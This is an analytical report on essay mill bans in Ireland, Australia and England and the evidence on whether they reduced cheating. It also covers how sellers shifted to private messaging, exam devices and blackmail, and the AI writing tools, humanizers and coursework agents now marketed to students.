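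A provider that offers lawful tutoring can still break the law by selling an essay, because the English and Australian definitions both apply to the particular piece of work. Selling both mainly makes violations harder to prove. A payment marked "tuition" could be for tutoring or for an essay, and an investigator may need to see the customer's order to tell which. Businesses that sell both are also harder for TEQSA to block.

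Mills also use tutoring as a disguise when they hire writers. *On his first day at Sydney Uni, Aaron joined a group chat* (Powers, 2026) reports that cheating companies advertise jobs in "tutoring" or "study assistance" to high-performing students in Australia, and that the work turns out to be ghostwriting. A student who accepted could personally commit the offence, although one whom the company had misled might be able to plead a reasonable mistake.

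### Moving from websites to private messages

Investigators can sometimes prove illegal advertising from a public website alone. A private offer may be just as illegal, but they will usually see it only if the student shows it to them. TEQSA also cannot block a conversation as it blocks a web address.

Some sellers use public posts only to make first contact with customers. One of the Twitter accounts that The PIE News found after England's ban added Chinese hashtags to an English-language advertisement and gave a contact on the messaging app WeChat. Its profile offered essays and people to sit exams in students' place, and invited agents and writers to apply.

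In April 2024, TEQSA told universities that traffic to cheating sites had fallen, but that it was receiving more reports of sellers emailing students individually or approaching them through class groups in messaging apps. It suggested that its enforcement and generative AI might explain both changes.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. Social media groups were already part of the Australian market by the start of 2022, when The PIE News described a "well-established ecosystem" of providers inside and outside the country. TEQSA did not block its first 40 sites under the faster procedure until that August.

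Sellers also message students in Britain, where no authority is known to have blocked essay mills on a similar scale. InterCardiff reported that Sanjana Srinivasan was packing for her master's degree at Cardiff University in August 2024 when an Instagram account offered her "Free A+ Essays". The sender knew which university she was joining. Thomas Lancaster, a researcher who helped coin the term "contract cheating", told InterCardiff's student journalists that sellers befriend new students through fake profiles and introduce them to a firm once they start to struggle.

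Blocking may well have sped up the move to private messages in Australia. But even without a ban, a seller who contacts students before term starts has the advantage of reaching them before they search for a competitor.

Private sellers can use one customer to find others in the same class. According to Lancaster, some firms ask customers about other students on the module, or use a customer's password to search the university's learning system for potential buyers. TEQSA's *Sector update* warns universities that cheating services persuade students to share their login details and then use them to access sensitive information.

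### Recruiting on Australian campuses

Cheating services were advertised on campus before the current Australian networks emerged. TEQSA's *Material promoting cheating services displayed on campuses* describes posters and stickers offering "assignment help". TEQSA's *Sector alert* (February 2026) describes more organised activity, with recruiters approaching students in person to promote cheating services and collect contact details. According to the alert, some recruiters may have been past customers acting under threat of blackmail.

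On his first day, a University of Sydney student whom Powers calls Aaron met recruiters who had badges with QR codes. They said the codes would help him meet other new students and find tutoring. The code led to a WeChat group of more than 400 people, many of whom seemed to be students posting selfies on campus.

Aaron was soon receiving up to four friend requests a day from people who asked about his classes. After about a week, the person behind one of these accounts deleted its photographs and began selling him tutoring. Others did the same. Their offers included leaked exam papers for around A$200 to A$300 each, as well as hidden cameras and microphones. Aaron, who grew up in Hong Kong, thought the recruiters chose him because he looked Chinese. They spoke to him in Mandarin.

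Recruiting this way makes it hard to link the people on campus to an illegal sale. Handing out a QR code for a student group and a tutoring service is not obviously an offence, and the illegal offer comes later, from an account under another name. To prosecute the recruiter for advertising or arranging a cheating service, investigators would have to show that the group existed for that purpose and that the recruiter was part of the scheme.

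Adam Bridgeman, a pro vice-chancellor at the university, told Powers that companies set up stalls in a park and streets near the campus, which the university has to patrol. Aaron said the recruiters had since disappeared. The patrols may have driven them away, but the recruiters also didn't need to return to reach students they could already message.

### Selling exam devices and live answers

In June 2026, another Sydney student left an economics exam and found images of some of its questions on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. SBS News (2026) reports that sellers of hidden cameras were using the images as advertisements to show that their equipment could send pictures out of an exam room in real time. The university later confirmed leaks from 10 subjects.

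The student union at the University of Melbourne reported similar allegations the same month. Its *Contract Cheating Operations Allegedly Active within the University of Melbourne* describes social media posts claiming that syndicates supplied students with cameras and earpieces. The evidence from Sydney is stronger because the university itself confirmed the leaks.

An SBS reporter posed as an international student and approached five sellers on Douyin. According to Powers, all five offered a hidden camera and an earpiece. The equipment cost the equivalent of A$626 to A$1,044 to rent and A$1,672 to A$2,298 to buy. One seller said the student could find someone to supply the answers or pay extra for "teachers who have graduated in the same discipline".

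Renting out a camera for cheating in an exam may have different legal consequences from also supplying a "teacher" who works out the answers. The Australian ban covers exams, and the teacher is doing work that the candidate must do personally, so a seller who supplies both seems to be offering a cheating service. A seller who only rents out the camera has not clearly provided or undertaken any work, and could argue that the ban does not apply. Someone who sells a leaked paper containing questions but no answers could make the same argument. Other criminal laws might cover these sales, but the ban's definition does not fit them well.

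Illegal advertising may be easier to prove. The image of the economics exam had the University of Sydney's course code and hashtags for the university. TEQSA used similar details in 2021 to show that Assignmenthelp4you was targeting students in Australia. A post with such details could support a case for illegal advertising if the same seller also advertised live answers and TEQSA could find out who was behind the account.

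The ban probably did not create this market. Universities have been returning to supervised, in-person exams, as CQUniversity's *Unis are going back to in‑person exams* describes, and sellers have adapted because students can't use a bought essay in those exams. Sellers may not always need the "teachers", either, because AI-enabled glasses can already answer some exam questions from poor images.

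### Blackmail and why customers stay silent

A student who buys an essay gives the seller their name, payment details and written proof of the purchase. The seller can threaten to send these to the university or a future employer. The threat can last for years, and Bridgeman warned that former students might face blackmail once they held important government jobs. The Lowy Institute's *Contract cheating* treats this as a national security risk.

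Blackmailers demand class materials, past assessments, other students' contact details and access to university systems as well as money, according to TEQSA's 2024 alert. These demands help the seller stay in business by providing new material to sell and new potential customers. A customer who is forced to recruit classmates then has even more to hide.

The barrister Daniel Sokol describes a more elaborate approach in *When the essay mill pretends to be your friend*. A healthcare student he calls John paid £300 for a 3,000-word essay. The company then told John that the Department for Education was investigating the essay's copyright and had involved his tutors. It forwarded an email that appeared to come from the department and named the tutors. The company offered to resolve the matter for £1,200.

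John could not afford the company's price, so the company reduced it to £1,000 and suggested that he borrow the money. Sokol advised him to agree so that the company would send its bank details. Sokol then wrote to the company as John's lawyer, citing the bank details, fraud offences, consumer law and the English ban. The company agreed to drop the matter three hours later.

No prosecution under the English ban is known, but the ban was still of some use to John because it gave his lawyer something to threaten the company with in return. Sokol had offered to take the matter no further if the company left John alone, so the letter protected one customer but did not bring the seller to court.

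John had not yet handed in the essay when he considered confessing to his university. Sokol talked him out of it, expecting the university to investigate and punish him for attempting to cheat. This was probably sensible advice for John, and it shows why the authorities hear so little from customers. International students have another reason to keep quiet. TEQSA's *Protect yourself from illegal commercial cheating services* warns that they can lose their visa for using one.

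Some sellers have even contacted the regulator themselves. Helen Gniel, then head of TEQSA's integrity unit, said that people had written to the agency to complain that a student had not paid them for doing all the work. They wanted TEQSA to take away the student's degree, according to The Australia Today's *‘Blackmail’ of students engaged in contract cheating prompts crackdown by Australian universities*. These sellers were confessing to the agency that enforces the ban, and apparently thought the student had more to lose.

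TEQSA tells universities to make sure students know where to get help with blackmail. Students might be more likely to ask for help if universities promised not to use what they reported as evidence against them. But a student about to be caught could report a threat to escape punishment. A university could reduce that risk by limiting the promise to students it was not already investigating and still requiring them to redo the work.

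Sellers were already blackmailing customers before the bans, as cases at Coventry University that came to light in 2018 show. In 2024 TEQSA received reports that sellers were targeting customers for blackmail more often. Sellers losing new orders to enforcement or AI would have a reason to extract more from old customers, but there are no reliable figures on whether this happened.

### Sellers that left Australia

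The best evidence that a ban changed where mills do business is that some sites shut out Australian customers. The Financial Times reported in late 2021 that 105 of the 2,061 companies on a TEQSA list, about 5%, had blocked access to their sites from Australia. The ban had been in force for just over a year, and TEQSA had only just obtained its first court order against a site. The ban is the likely cause, since there is no obvious commercial reason for so many sellers to refuse customers from one rich country.

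The newspaper also identified 136 names on the list that their owners had abandoned. These are much weaker evidence that mills withdrew, because mills often change names to escape legal action or a bad reputation and then keep operating.

In 2022, Information Age's *Australians blocked from cheating sites* reported that "many operators have abandoned the Australian market" and were increasing their efforts in other countries. If so, Australia's ban moved some of the problem abroad. But many popular sellers had stayed, including the 40 sites TEQSA blocked that August.

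No similar count appears to exist for Ireland or England. Researchers could make one by trying to order from each country and recording which sites refuse. They would also have to check whether a business that refuses a customer on one site accepts them through a site with another name.

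## Whether the bans reduced cheating

No known study compares how many students bought assignments before and after any of the three bans. Other signs of a successful ban could include fewer sellers, fewer visits to their websites, higher prices, or fewer students who think buying an essay is acceptable. The available evidence covers only some of these signs, and most of it consists of single measurements with no earlier baseline.

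| Possible sign of success | Ireland | Australia | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer sellers** | No published count | 105 sites refused Australian visitors by late 2021 | 932 mills counted across the UK before the ban, no known count since |
| **Fewer visits** | No known figures | Halved between late 2021 and late 2022 | No known figures |
| **Higher prices** | No known figures | No known figures | No known figures |
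| **Fewer buyers** | No known national survey | One good estimate, apparently made after the ban | No known before-and-after survey |
| **Changed attitudes** | No known before-and-after survey | No known before-and-after survey | No known before-and-after survey |

Chris Skidmore, an MP who introduced a bill to ban essay mills, found 932 of them in Britain, up from 881 in October 2020, according to Study International. Even a newer count would be hard to interpret, because one company can run many sites.

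Essay mill prices would be even harder to interpret. A ban should raise them, since sellers take more risk and must work harder to find customers, but free chatbots should lower them. An unchanged price could mean that neither had any effect or that the two effects cancelled out.

### How many students buy assignments

Campaigners for the bans often said that one in seven recent graduates had paid someone to do an assignment. The Irish Times' *Academic cheating using paid-for essays ‘poses threat to integrity of third level’* repeated the figure but acknowledged that the scale of cheating in Ireland was hard to estimate. The figure came from a review of earlier surveys by Phil Newton of Swansea University, in which 15.7% of students admitted paying for work in studies since 2014. The surveys defined contract cheating in different ways, so their average is hard to apply to any one country.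 Tracey Bretag's Australian survey, published in 2018, found a rate of 5.78% for the behaviours it counted, and other Australian estimates were between 2% and 3.5%.

All these figures depend on students confessing. Guy Curtis, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and his colleagues tried to correct for this in a survey of 4,098 students at six Australian universities and six independent colleges. Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* describes their method, called the Bayesian truth serum. Students reported their own behaviour, then guessed how many others bought work and how many of those buyers would admit it. The method gives a higher honesty score to answers that are more common than the students predicted. Someone who has bought an essay will usually think that others underestimate how common this is, so they should expect confessing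 to score well.

According to the University of Western Australia's *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*, half the students surveyed had an incentive to tell the truth, and 2.46 times as many of them admitted submitting ghost-written work as in the half given ordinary survey instructions. The researchers then adjusted for buyers who still kept quiet, using students' guesses about what share of buyers would admit it. For example, if 2% confess and students think only a quarter of buyers would, the estimated rate is about 8%.

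Curtis and his colleagues estimated that 7.9% of students had bought and submitted work from a commercial service, and that 11.4% had used ready-made work from file-sharing sites. Some students in the second group may have used sites that were more like shared libraries than essay mills. Having a first language other than English was the strongest demographic predictor of buying work.

The 7.9% estimate is higher than the older Australian ones mainly because of the method, so it doesn't show that cheating rose. It also can't show the ban's effect. HR Career's *Cheating seen higher than ever* dates the survey to the end of the year before the results appeared, probably 2020. That would be only a few months after the ban took effect, so many of the students would have been describing purchases made before it. The survey would be a valuable baseline if someone repeated it with the same questions,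 but no repeat is known.

Britain has nothing comparable. In July 2022, days after the English ban began, Daniel Sokol's legal practice commissioned a poll of 900 undergraduates. One in six admitted cheating in an online exam that year, and a third of all respondents thought cheating was only mildly wrong or not wrong at all, according to Times Higher Education's *One in six UK students admits cheating in online exams* (2022). Students described messaging a friend, searching Google and asking parents to check answers, none of which involves an essay mill.

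A YouGov poll of 1,027 undergraduates in the summer of 2025 found that one in seven had submitted work partly or entirely produced by AI (Times Higher Education, *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, 2025). The poll included only domestic students, which would be a serious gap in a study of essay mills, since sellers heavily target international students.

A document on measuring attitudes to academic integrity, published by QQI (2026), discusses adapting an established international survey for Ireland, where nobody had run it nationally. Even if that work goes ahead, it will start more than six years after the ban.

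### Why detected cases are a poor measure

Universities can count only the students they catch. In Sokol's poll, 5% of those who admitted cheating said they had been caught. If a university caught twice that share while cheating fell by a quarter, its recorded cases would rise by half.

Something like this may have happened at Deakin University in Melbourne. *UNSW's rising academic misconduct*, published by Noise at UNSW, reports that Deakin recorded 232 cases of contract cheating in 2021 and 514 in 2022. The number rose to 969 in 2023 and 1,179 in 2024. Deakin's *Student Academic Integrity 2024 Annual Report* attributes the growth in detection to new technology that searches for contract cheating across the university after each study period. Staff were also investigating old cases involving students who were about to graduate.

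At the University of New South Wales, by contrast, proven contract cheating cases fell from 232 in 2023 to 132 in 2024. Both universities were subject to the same ban, and their students could use the same chatbots, so the difference probably has more to do with how each university sets assessments, looks for cheating and classifies it.

The University of Sydney recorded 940 contract cheating cases in 2023, more than double the year before, according to City Hub's *Sydney University Revokes 13 Degrees Amid Contract Cheating Surge*. Its total for all types of breach fell in 2024, but the university's integrity office suspects that staff are missing or not reporting cases, and does not expect AI to make contract cheating less common.

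AI has also changed what the misconduct categories cover. Of Deakin's 1,179 contract cheating cases in 2024, 427 involved the misuse of generative AI. A student who used a free chatbot can therefore be counted with one who paid a ghostwriter. The University of New South Wales counts AI cases separately, and they rose from 166 in 2023 to 530 in 2024 (UNSW, 2025). The university treated two-thirds of the proven AI cases as low-level plagiarism.

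The best-known British figures on AI cheating come from freedom of information requests to 155 universities, 131 of which supplied data. Greenberg's *Thousands of UK Students Using AI to Cheat* reports that these universities recorded nearly 7,000 proven cases of AI misconduct in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. More than a quarter of the universities did not yet record AI misuse separately, so the true number of proven cases was probably higher. Ordinary plagiarism had fallen from 19 cases per 1,000 students to 15.2, perhaps because some students were using AI to generate text they would once have copied.

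Those figures are now more than two years old, and no later count on the same scale is known. More recent local figures show that a low count can be misleading. *No AI-related misconduct referrals since 2023/24* (Tobias, October 2026) reported that Durham University's Senate Discipline Committee had received no AI cases since that year. Durham students are unlikely to have stopped misusing AI just as it became better and more popular. Staff may be settling cases at a lower level or be unable to prove them. Researchers at the University of Reading found that AI-written work escaped detection 94% of the time when they submitted it for assessment.

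Comparing recorded cheating cases over time could soon become harder. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle, Westminster and Southampton are ending their contracts with Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism. A change in recorded cases at these universities might reflect the loss of the software rather than a change in cheating.

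Irish records are even less complete. The broadcaster RTÉ counted about 500 cases of AI cheating in a year, but University College Dublin, Trinity and several other large universities did not separate AI cases from other plagiarism. RTÉ reported 71 cases at the Technological University of Dublin and 68 at the National College of Ireland. Ireland's National Academic Integrity Network advises colleges against using AI detectors because they can accuse innocent students. A college that follows this advice may well record fewer cases than one that doesn't.

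The University of Galway identified 298 suspected AI cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *416 cases of students suspected of using AI to cheat*. It found only four suspected cases of contract cheating in 2024. This might mean that few Galway students pay for work, but a competent ghostwriter's work is also harder for lecturers to detect than AI use. The Irish Times (2022) found at least 1,500 reported cases of cheating over three years, but that total does not separate essay mill use from plagiarism and exam cheating, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

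### The pandemic and free chatbots

Even with good surveys, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the bans, because each began close to a much larger change in how students were assessed. Ireland's ban began four months before universities closed their campuses, and Australia's began while many were still teaching online. Unsupervised exams created new opportunities to cheat, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make both bans look less effective than they were. England's ban began as students were returning to campus, so the same comparison would probably make it look more effective than it was.

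After OpenAI released ChatGPT, experts were saying by March 2023 that chatbots might threaten essay mills far more than legislation had, according to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘under threat from rise of ChatGPT’* (2023).

Sales figures from one website support them. The site referred people searching for essays to companies that sold them, for a commission. In 2022 it received 418,441 clicks, which led to 2,035 orders. The next year it received 402,723 clicks but only 287 orders. The owner, Dmitry Leiko, blamed ChatGPT, according to the advertising company PropellerAds. One site cannot represent the whole market, and the published figures don't show which countries the customers came from. But the 86% fall in orders is too large to attribute to the English ban, which covers a small part of the world.

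Web traffic can be a misleading measure of a ban's effect. Visits to Leiko's site fell by only 4% while sales collapsed.

Spain, which had no similar ban, offers a rough comparison. *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, by Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues, tracked visits to 44 Spanish cheating sites. Traffic from ordinary search results surged during the pandemic and declined from 2023, as AI tools spread. A related analysis of 63 sites, *Contract Cheating Websites in Spain* (2025), found that traffic grew particularly between 2021 and 2023. It also called for developing legal frameworks, which suggests Spanish sellers faced little legal pressure when their traffic began to fall.

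Chegg's accounts allow a similar comparison for paid homework help. The company lost 72% of its Australian subscribers between 2022 and 2025, but it also lost about 65% worldwide. At the worldwide rate, it would have kept about 41,500 Australian subscribers instead of about 33,100. The worldwide decline, which Australian law cannot explain, therefore accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the Australian loss.

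AI was probably the main cause of that trend, but universities in many countries were also moving back to supervised exams. The remaining tenth is a generous estimate of the effect of TEQSA's lawsuit and other Australian pressures after 2022. It doesn't cover the ban's earlier effect, because the comparison starts two years after the ban. Chegg also had many customers who used it honestly, so its losses are an imperfect guide to how essay mills fared.

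### Why essay mills still have customers

Chatbots took much of the essay mills' business. Carrigan's *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?* discusses traffic data collected by Joseph Thibault, who found that visits to the mills had fallen significantly but that the mills had survived. Visits to AI services that specifically offer students help with writing had jumped.

Some mills now rewrite chatbot-written text for students and promise that detection software will not flag it. Turnitin describes this as a growing part of the business. Turnitin sells detection software and benefits if universities are worried, but other evidence supports its account. InterCardiff reported that a seller who approached a student at Cardiff offered free plagiarism and AI checks with its essays. The University of Sydney found through its own intelligence work that some providers were using AI to improve what they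 sold.

Carrigan suggests that universities may have helped the mills by making students anxious about what counts as cheating with AI. A nervous student might pay for a supposedly human essay because it seems safer than using a chatbot. The student has no easy way to check who wrote the essay, and the mill may have generated it with a chatbot the student could have used for free.

The decline in human ghostwriting is hard to measure because a mill that replaces its writers with AI may keep the same website and customers, so its traffic would not change. Its prices might fall, but so would its costs. If a ban is meant to stop businesses from selling finished assignments, such a mill has escaped it as fully as one that still employs writers in Kenya.

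### Did the bans deter students?

The best evidence that a ban worked comes from Australia, where some sellers stopped serving local customers and visits to cheating sites halved before ChatGPT was released. Spanish traffic grew over roughly the same period, so the Australian fall was not simply part of a worldwide decline.

The comparison is loose. The researchers in Spain tracked different sites by a different method, and Spanish and Australian universities returned to normal exams at different times. The comparison also supports website blocking more than the offence, because a blocked page can stop students who don't fear the law or have never heard of it.

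Direct evidence shows that demand continued after the services became illegal. Charles Darwin University, in northern Australia, blocked 2,084 suspect websites on its network. In one month it recorded almost 10,000 attempts to reach them, more than the number of people on campus, according to Times Higher Education's *Essay mill websites ‘get more hits than there are people on campus’* (2022). The ban had then been in force for nearly two years. One determined student could account for many attempts, and some visitors may only have been curious, but so many attempts make it unlikely that the law had frightened most students away.

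There is more reason to doubt that the ban deterred students in England, where there is no record of a prosecution and any effect depended on students caring that the business was illegal. No known study has tested whether they did. Irish students were in much the same position. Either ban may still have deterred some students, but there are no Irish or English figures that could distinguish a small effect from none.

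Australia's blocks probably reduced visits to essay mills before ChatGPT, but the effect of the offences alone is unproven in all three countries. Casual buyers were probably the easiest students for a ban to deter, since they had no regular seller and a warning might have put them off. They were also the most likely to switch to a free chatbot. Since 2023, a ban on human ghostwriting has therefore had fewer casual buyers to deter, and those who stopped buying essays may still be submitting work they did not write.

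## AI tools marketed for students' assessed work

Students who once paid a ghostwriter can now use software to write an essay, reword it, add references, answer an online quiz or complete a whole course. Some of this software comes from tiny start-ups and some from large companies with many customers who never cheat. A regulator needs to know what a product does, how its maker advertises it and which other companies it depends on.

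### The market in 2023

Noëlle Gaumann and Michael Veale of University College London surveyed these products in October 2023 for *AI providers as criminal essay mills*. They used web searches and the then-new archives of advertisements that EU law requires large platforms to publish. Veale said the archives showed AI essay mill adverts "bombarding students" on TikTok and Meta's platforms, according to Times Higher Education's *AI writing services proliferating despite essay mill bans* (2023).

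The study described 11 products, including EssayAid. Most seemed to be AI wrappers, which are products that add an interface and instructions to another company's AI model and are sold for a particular use. AITaskWizard cost US$3.99 a month and was advertised as "perfect for A-level and GCSE students", who are teenagers taking English school exams. It had no terms and conditions and gave no address, and Gaumann and Veale suspected that one person was running it. BrainstormGPT, from a company in Singapore, offered meeting summaries on its website, but its adverts on Twitter and Instagram promised an essay in 20 minutes.

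Other products were humanizers, tools sold to reword AI-generated text so that detection software does not flag it. Phrasly advertised on Google and offered a refund if a detector caught its text. QuillBot, whose owner also runs the study site Course Hero, charged US$100 a year for a premium version that also let students check their work with a commercial plagiarism detector before handing it in. A third group dealt with references, which early chatbots often invented. Students could paste AI-generated text into Sourcely and get a list of real sources to cite.

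None of the essay generators and humanizers in the survey had a disclaimer against submitting the output for assessment, although nearly every essay mill has one. The makers of these tools may not have realised that essay mill laws could apply to them.

### What companies sell now

AI models have improved so much since 2023 that students rarely need a specialist product to produce an essay. In August 2026 a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that AI could complete almost all of its undergraduates' written assignments, according to Spitalniak's *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* (2026). A general-purpose chatbot can do this for free. Products that charge students therefore have to offer something more, such as convenience, protection from detection or submission of the work on the student's behalf.

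Companies still launch essay and homework generators. EduSolver appeared on 30 October 2026, offering "instant AI-powered homework help and assignment solutions", according to *EduSolver*, its listing in Awesome Indie's directory of new products. Students can upload a file or a photograph of the task. Barclay Littlewood's firm in Dubai offers an AI essay tool alongside work by human writers.

Some humanizers, such as Grubby AI, now come with an autotyper, which makes AI-generated text look as if a person typed it. Dripwriter, another autotyper, promises students that their essay "keeps working when you step away". Premium tools cost about US$10 to US$20 a month. Some customers are honest students who worry that a detector will wrongly flag their own writing.

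Mainstream writing software can now add references. Grammarly, which began 17 years ago as a spelling and grammar checker, can find passages that need citations, then generate and insert them, according to Daily Nous' *Grammarly Is a Cheating Machine* (2026). It can also look up a professor's marking criteria, predict the grade and revise the paper to improve it. Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* adds that Grammarly includes a chatbot based on GPT, OpenAI's family of models.

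Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can answer questions during an online test. Perplexity does not sell Comet as an exam tool, but the assistant can read any page the student has open, including pages behind a university login (Norman, *Perplexity Comet and online quizzes*, 2025). Google began adding a similar homework feature to its Chrome browser, then withdrew it, at least temporarily. Students have been able to get Comet free since September 2025, when it otherwise cost US$200 (Roytburg, *Perplexity’s 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student using his free AI*, 2025).

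The biggest change since the 2023 survey is the arrival of AI agents, which act in software on a user's behalf. Silent Student, from a Wyoming start-up called Eldorado Ignition, began recruiting college students around September 2026 with the slogan "Your nights, back". The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) reports that the student logs in to their school account through the app and chooses a course, and the agent finds the assignments and enters the answers. It works with Google Classroom and with Canvas, a course site that many universities use. On Canvas it can also write essays and submit them once the student approves them. It costs from US$11.99 a month for one or two subjects to US$49.99 for unlimited use.

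The company's video shows the agent completing a mock assignment in 3 minutes and 33 seconds and scoring 8 out of 8, but a seller's demonstration is weak evidence of how the product performs in real courses. Students don't need a specialist agent to automate coursework. Some in the United States already hand entire online courses to AI agents and spend the time on their phones or playing games, according to Sina's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting.

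General-purpose chatbots reach students mainly through free offers. OpenAI gave college students free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid service, with the message "Here to help you through finals", and Google and Perplexity offered students a free year of their products. Perplexity also paid people US$20 for each American student they persuaded to download Comet, according to The Verge's *Tech companies don't care that students use their AI agents to cheat*. These offers don't mention submitting the output, and a student could use a chatbot honestly to prepare for finals.

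### How companies advertise to students

In June 2026, the New York Times reporter Dana Goldstein reported that both large companies and start-ups promote these tools on TikTok and YouTube. Her article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), describes videos that promised college and high school students they would not get caught. Only some of the videos were labelled as advertising.

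Start-ups made the most direct promises. The technology influencer Carter Smith showed viewers how Grubby AI could make a ChatGPT essay look like a person's work. Hot Air's *AI cheating is becoming impossible to detect* (2026) quotes newspaper passages saying that TikTok did not label the video as an advert, although Smith had earlier said he was a paid partner of Grubby AI. A clip about Grubby AI had nearly half a million views. Another app, Typeflo, told students they could watch YouTube and eat a sandwich while it wrote their essays. Its registered owner, a medical professor, told the newspaper that his teenage son had developed and marketed it.

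Established companies were more careful about what they said. Grammarly tells students to use its text generator "responsibly" and to cite it, but one of its TikTok posts invited them to detect AI phrasing and "choose edits that feel true to you". GPTZero, known for detecting AI-generated text, can also write a complete paper with citations in seconds. Constantin (2026) recounts in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that Goldstein found a marketer had promoted GPTZero through a fake teaching assistant on TikTok. Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, bought GPTZero in 2026, according to Tech Brew's *The AI writing loop is eating itself*. The same company can now profit from detecting AI writing and from tools that help students avoid detection.

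Perplexity's advertising contradicted its chief executive. Marc Watkins, who works on AI and teaching at the University of Mississippi, wrote in *An Open Letter to Perplexity AI* that videos for Comet on the company's Facebook page used student-aged influencers and presented cheating as a main attraction. He refused to use the product because of these videos. But when the chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, saw a student using Comet to cheat in October 2025, he replied, "Absolutely don't do this". Perplexity later told Goldstein that an advertising agency had "taken liberties" and that it had cut ties with the agency.

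George Cusack, who directs AI academic initiatives at Carleton College, told Goldstein that he found apps openly marketed for cheating less of a problem than those marketed as "help". A student who installs Grubby AI knows what it is for, whereas one who installs Grammarly to fix commas may gradually let it do more of the writing. For an investigator, an advert that promises students they won't get caught is much better evidence than one that offers help with editing.

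### The companies behind each product

A wrapper or agent needs a model, a computer to run on, a way to reach students and usually a way to charge them. The table gives one current example of each kind of product.

| Kind of product | Example | Price to students | Companies it is known to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Essay or homework generator** | EduSolver | Not known | Awesome Indie, for publicity |
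| **Humanizer** | Grubby AI | Premium tools in this market cost US$10–20 a month | TikTok, for publicity |
| **Reference tool** | Grammarly | Free version, with paid upgrades | OpenAI, whose GPT models its chatbot is based on; TikTok |
| **Answers during online tests** | Comet | Free offer since September 2025 | Facebook, for publicity |
| **Coursework agent** | Silent Student | US$11.99–49.99 a month | Canvas and Google Classroom, where it does the work |
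| **General-purpose chatbot** | ChatGPT | Free version; temporary free offers of the paid one | OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot |

Advertising is the easiest part of this chain to trace because students have to see it. No known report identifies the payment company or web host behind Silent Student or Grubby AI, and Silent Student's model supplier is also unknown. These gaps make the sellers harder to find, because a payment company would know who receives the money and a host would know who rents the computers. Phone apps such as Friday, a Swiss company's essay writer included in the 2023 survey, also depend on an app store.

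Model suppliers can put pressure on developers who build apps on their models if they learn how those apps are advertised. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Watkins found that the developer of Moonbeam, an app that used an OpenAI model, was marketing it to students for cheating. He complained to OpenAI and criticised the developer on Twitter. By November the developer had removed the student plan and returned to general marketing, as Watkins recalls in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*. It isn't clear whether the complaint to OpenAI or the public criticism led to the change, and the app may have continued to write students' essays.

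This pressure may be weaker when the underlying software is open source. In February 2026 a company called Companion launched Einstein, an agent that claimed to watch lectures, write papers and submit homework on Canvas. According to Futurism's *AI-bert Einstein*, founder Advait Paliwal called it "OpenClaw as a student", after a popular open source agent. The education writer Stephen Downes reports that Michelle Kassorla tried it and concluded within minutes that it was just a wrapper around OpenClaw. Once a developer has downloaded open source software, nobody can take it away by closing an account, although the agent still needs a model.

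Course sites can't reliably keep AI agents out. Instructure, the company behind Canvas, checks some outside software that connects to its site, but it told The Verge that it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents". It said it could not control tools running on a student's own device.

### How vendors describe their products

Eldorado Ignition blames the education system. It told a reporter that students memorise information for tests and forget it immediately, that repetitive assignments take hours and teach little, and that many students were already using AI for them. It added that "the final responsibility lies with the students". Its policy allows it to close the accounts of professors and teaching assistants without notice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the product merely spares students pointless work, because professors are the people it would need to persuade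 of that.

Paliwal's more ambitious justification for Einstein was that he wanted to free people from the burden of academic labour, according to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*. The complaint about pointless assignments may be fair in some courses. But a student who uses Einstein for that reason still receives a grade that employers and other universities take as evidence that the student did the work.

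Large companies describe their tools as study aids. OpenAI says ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17, is meant to help them learn and "think critically", as Weldon reports in *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*. Jenny Maxwell, Superhuman's head of education, expects people to produce most future writing with AI, and estimated that about 10% of students' AI use is cheating. Her company has an interest in a low figure, but hers is close to the 9% of students who admitted outright cheating in a large study cited in Infobae's *Las trampas de los estudiantes se están volviendo imposibles de detectar* (2026), a Spanish version of Goldstein's article. However, the first figure is a share of AI use and the second a share of students, who may not count everything their university would call cheating.

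In May 2026 a student developer named Chuang said his university was investigating him for "creating an AI cheating tool", a description he disputed. He had advertised a precise plan for getting an A "with the least amount of work possible", according to UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in wind part 336* (2026). More than 1,000 students signed up before the university disabled his account. Planning how little to study is not cheating in itself, so whether the description was fair depends on what else the tool did.

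### How AI tools differ from essay mills

An AI tool can produce another essay at almost no cost, so sellers can charge a subscription instead of a price per page. A student who completed eight assignments a month on Silent Student's cheapest plan would pay about US$1.50 for each, while EduBirdie charged the Financial Times £199 for one essay in 2021. Low prices attract students who couldn't have afforded a mill. Subscription payments are also less useful as evidence, because a US$12 charge doesn't show what the student ordered or whether they submitted it.

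AI tools have no human writer to question or prosecute, or who might report a student over an unpaid bill. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each student, so universities may have no shared answers like those that exposed Chegg's users. But the seller or its model supplier may keep a record of the student's requests, which could be better evidence than an essay mill's emails.

AI tools deliver work in minutes, so a student can subscribe shortly before a deadline and submit the result before a warning or second thoughts have any effect. This speed also makes cheating possible in short online tests, where a student who posted a question to Chegg couldn't be sure that an expert would answer in time.

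Many uses of these tools are lawful. Software that rewords sentences can help students with dyslexia or those writing in a second language, and Comet can format citations and make study guides. Teachers in the same school may disagree about what is allowed. Fortune (2025) reported that some welcome Grammarly for checking grammar, while others forbid it because it also rewrites sentences. If a regulator blocked such a product the way it would block an essay mill, every student who uses it with permission would lose it.

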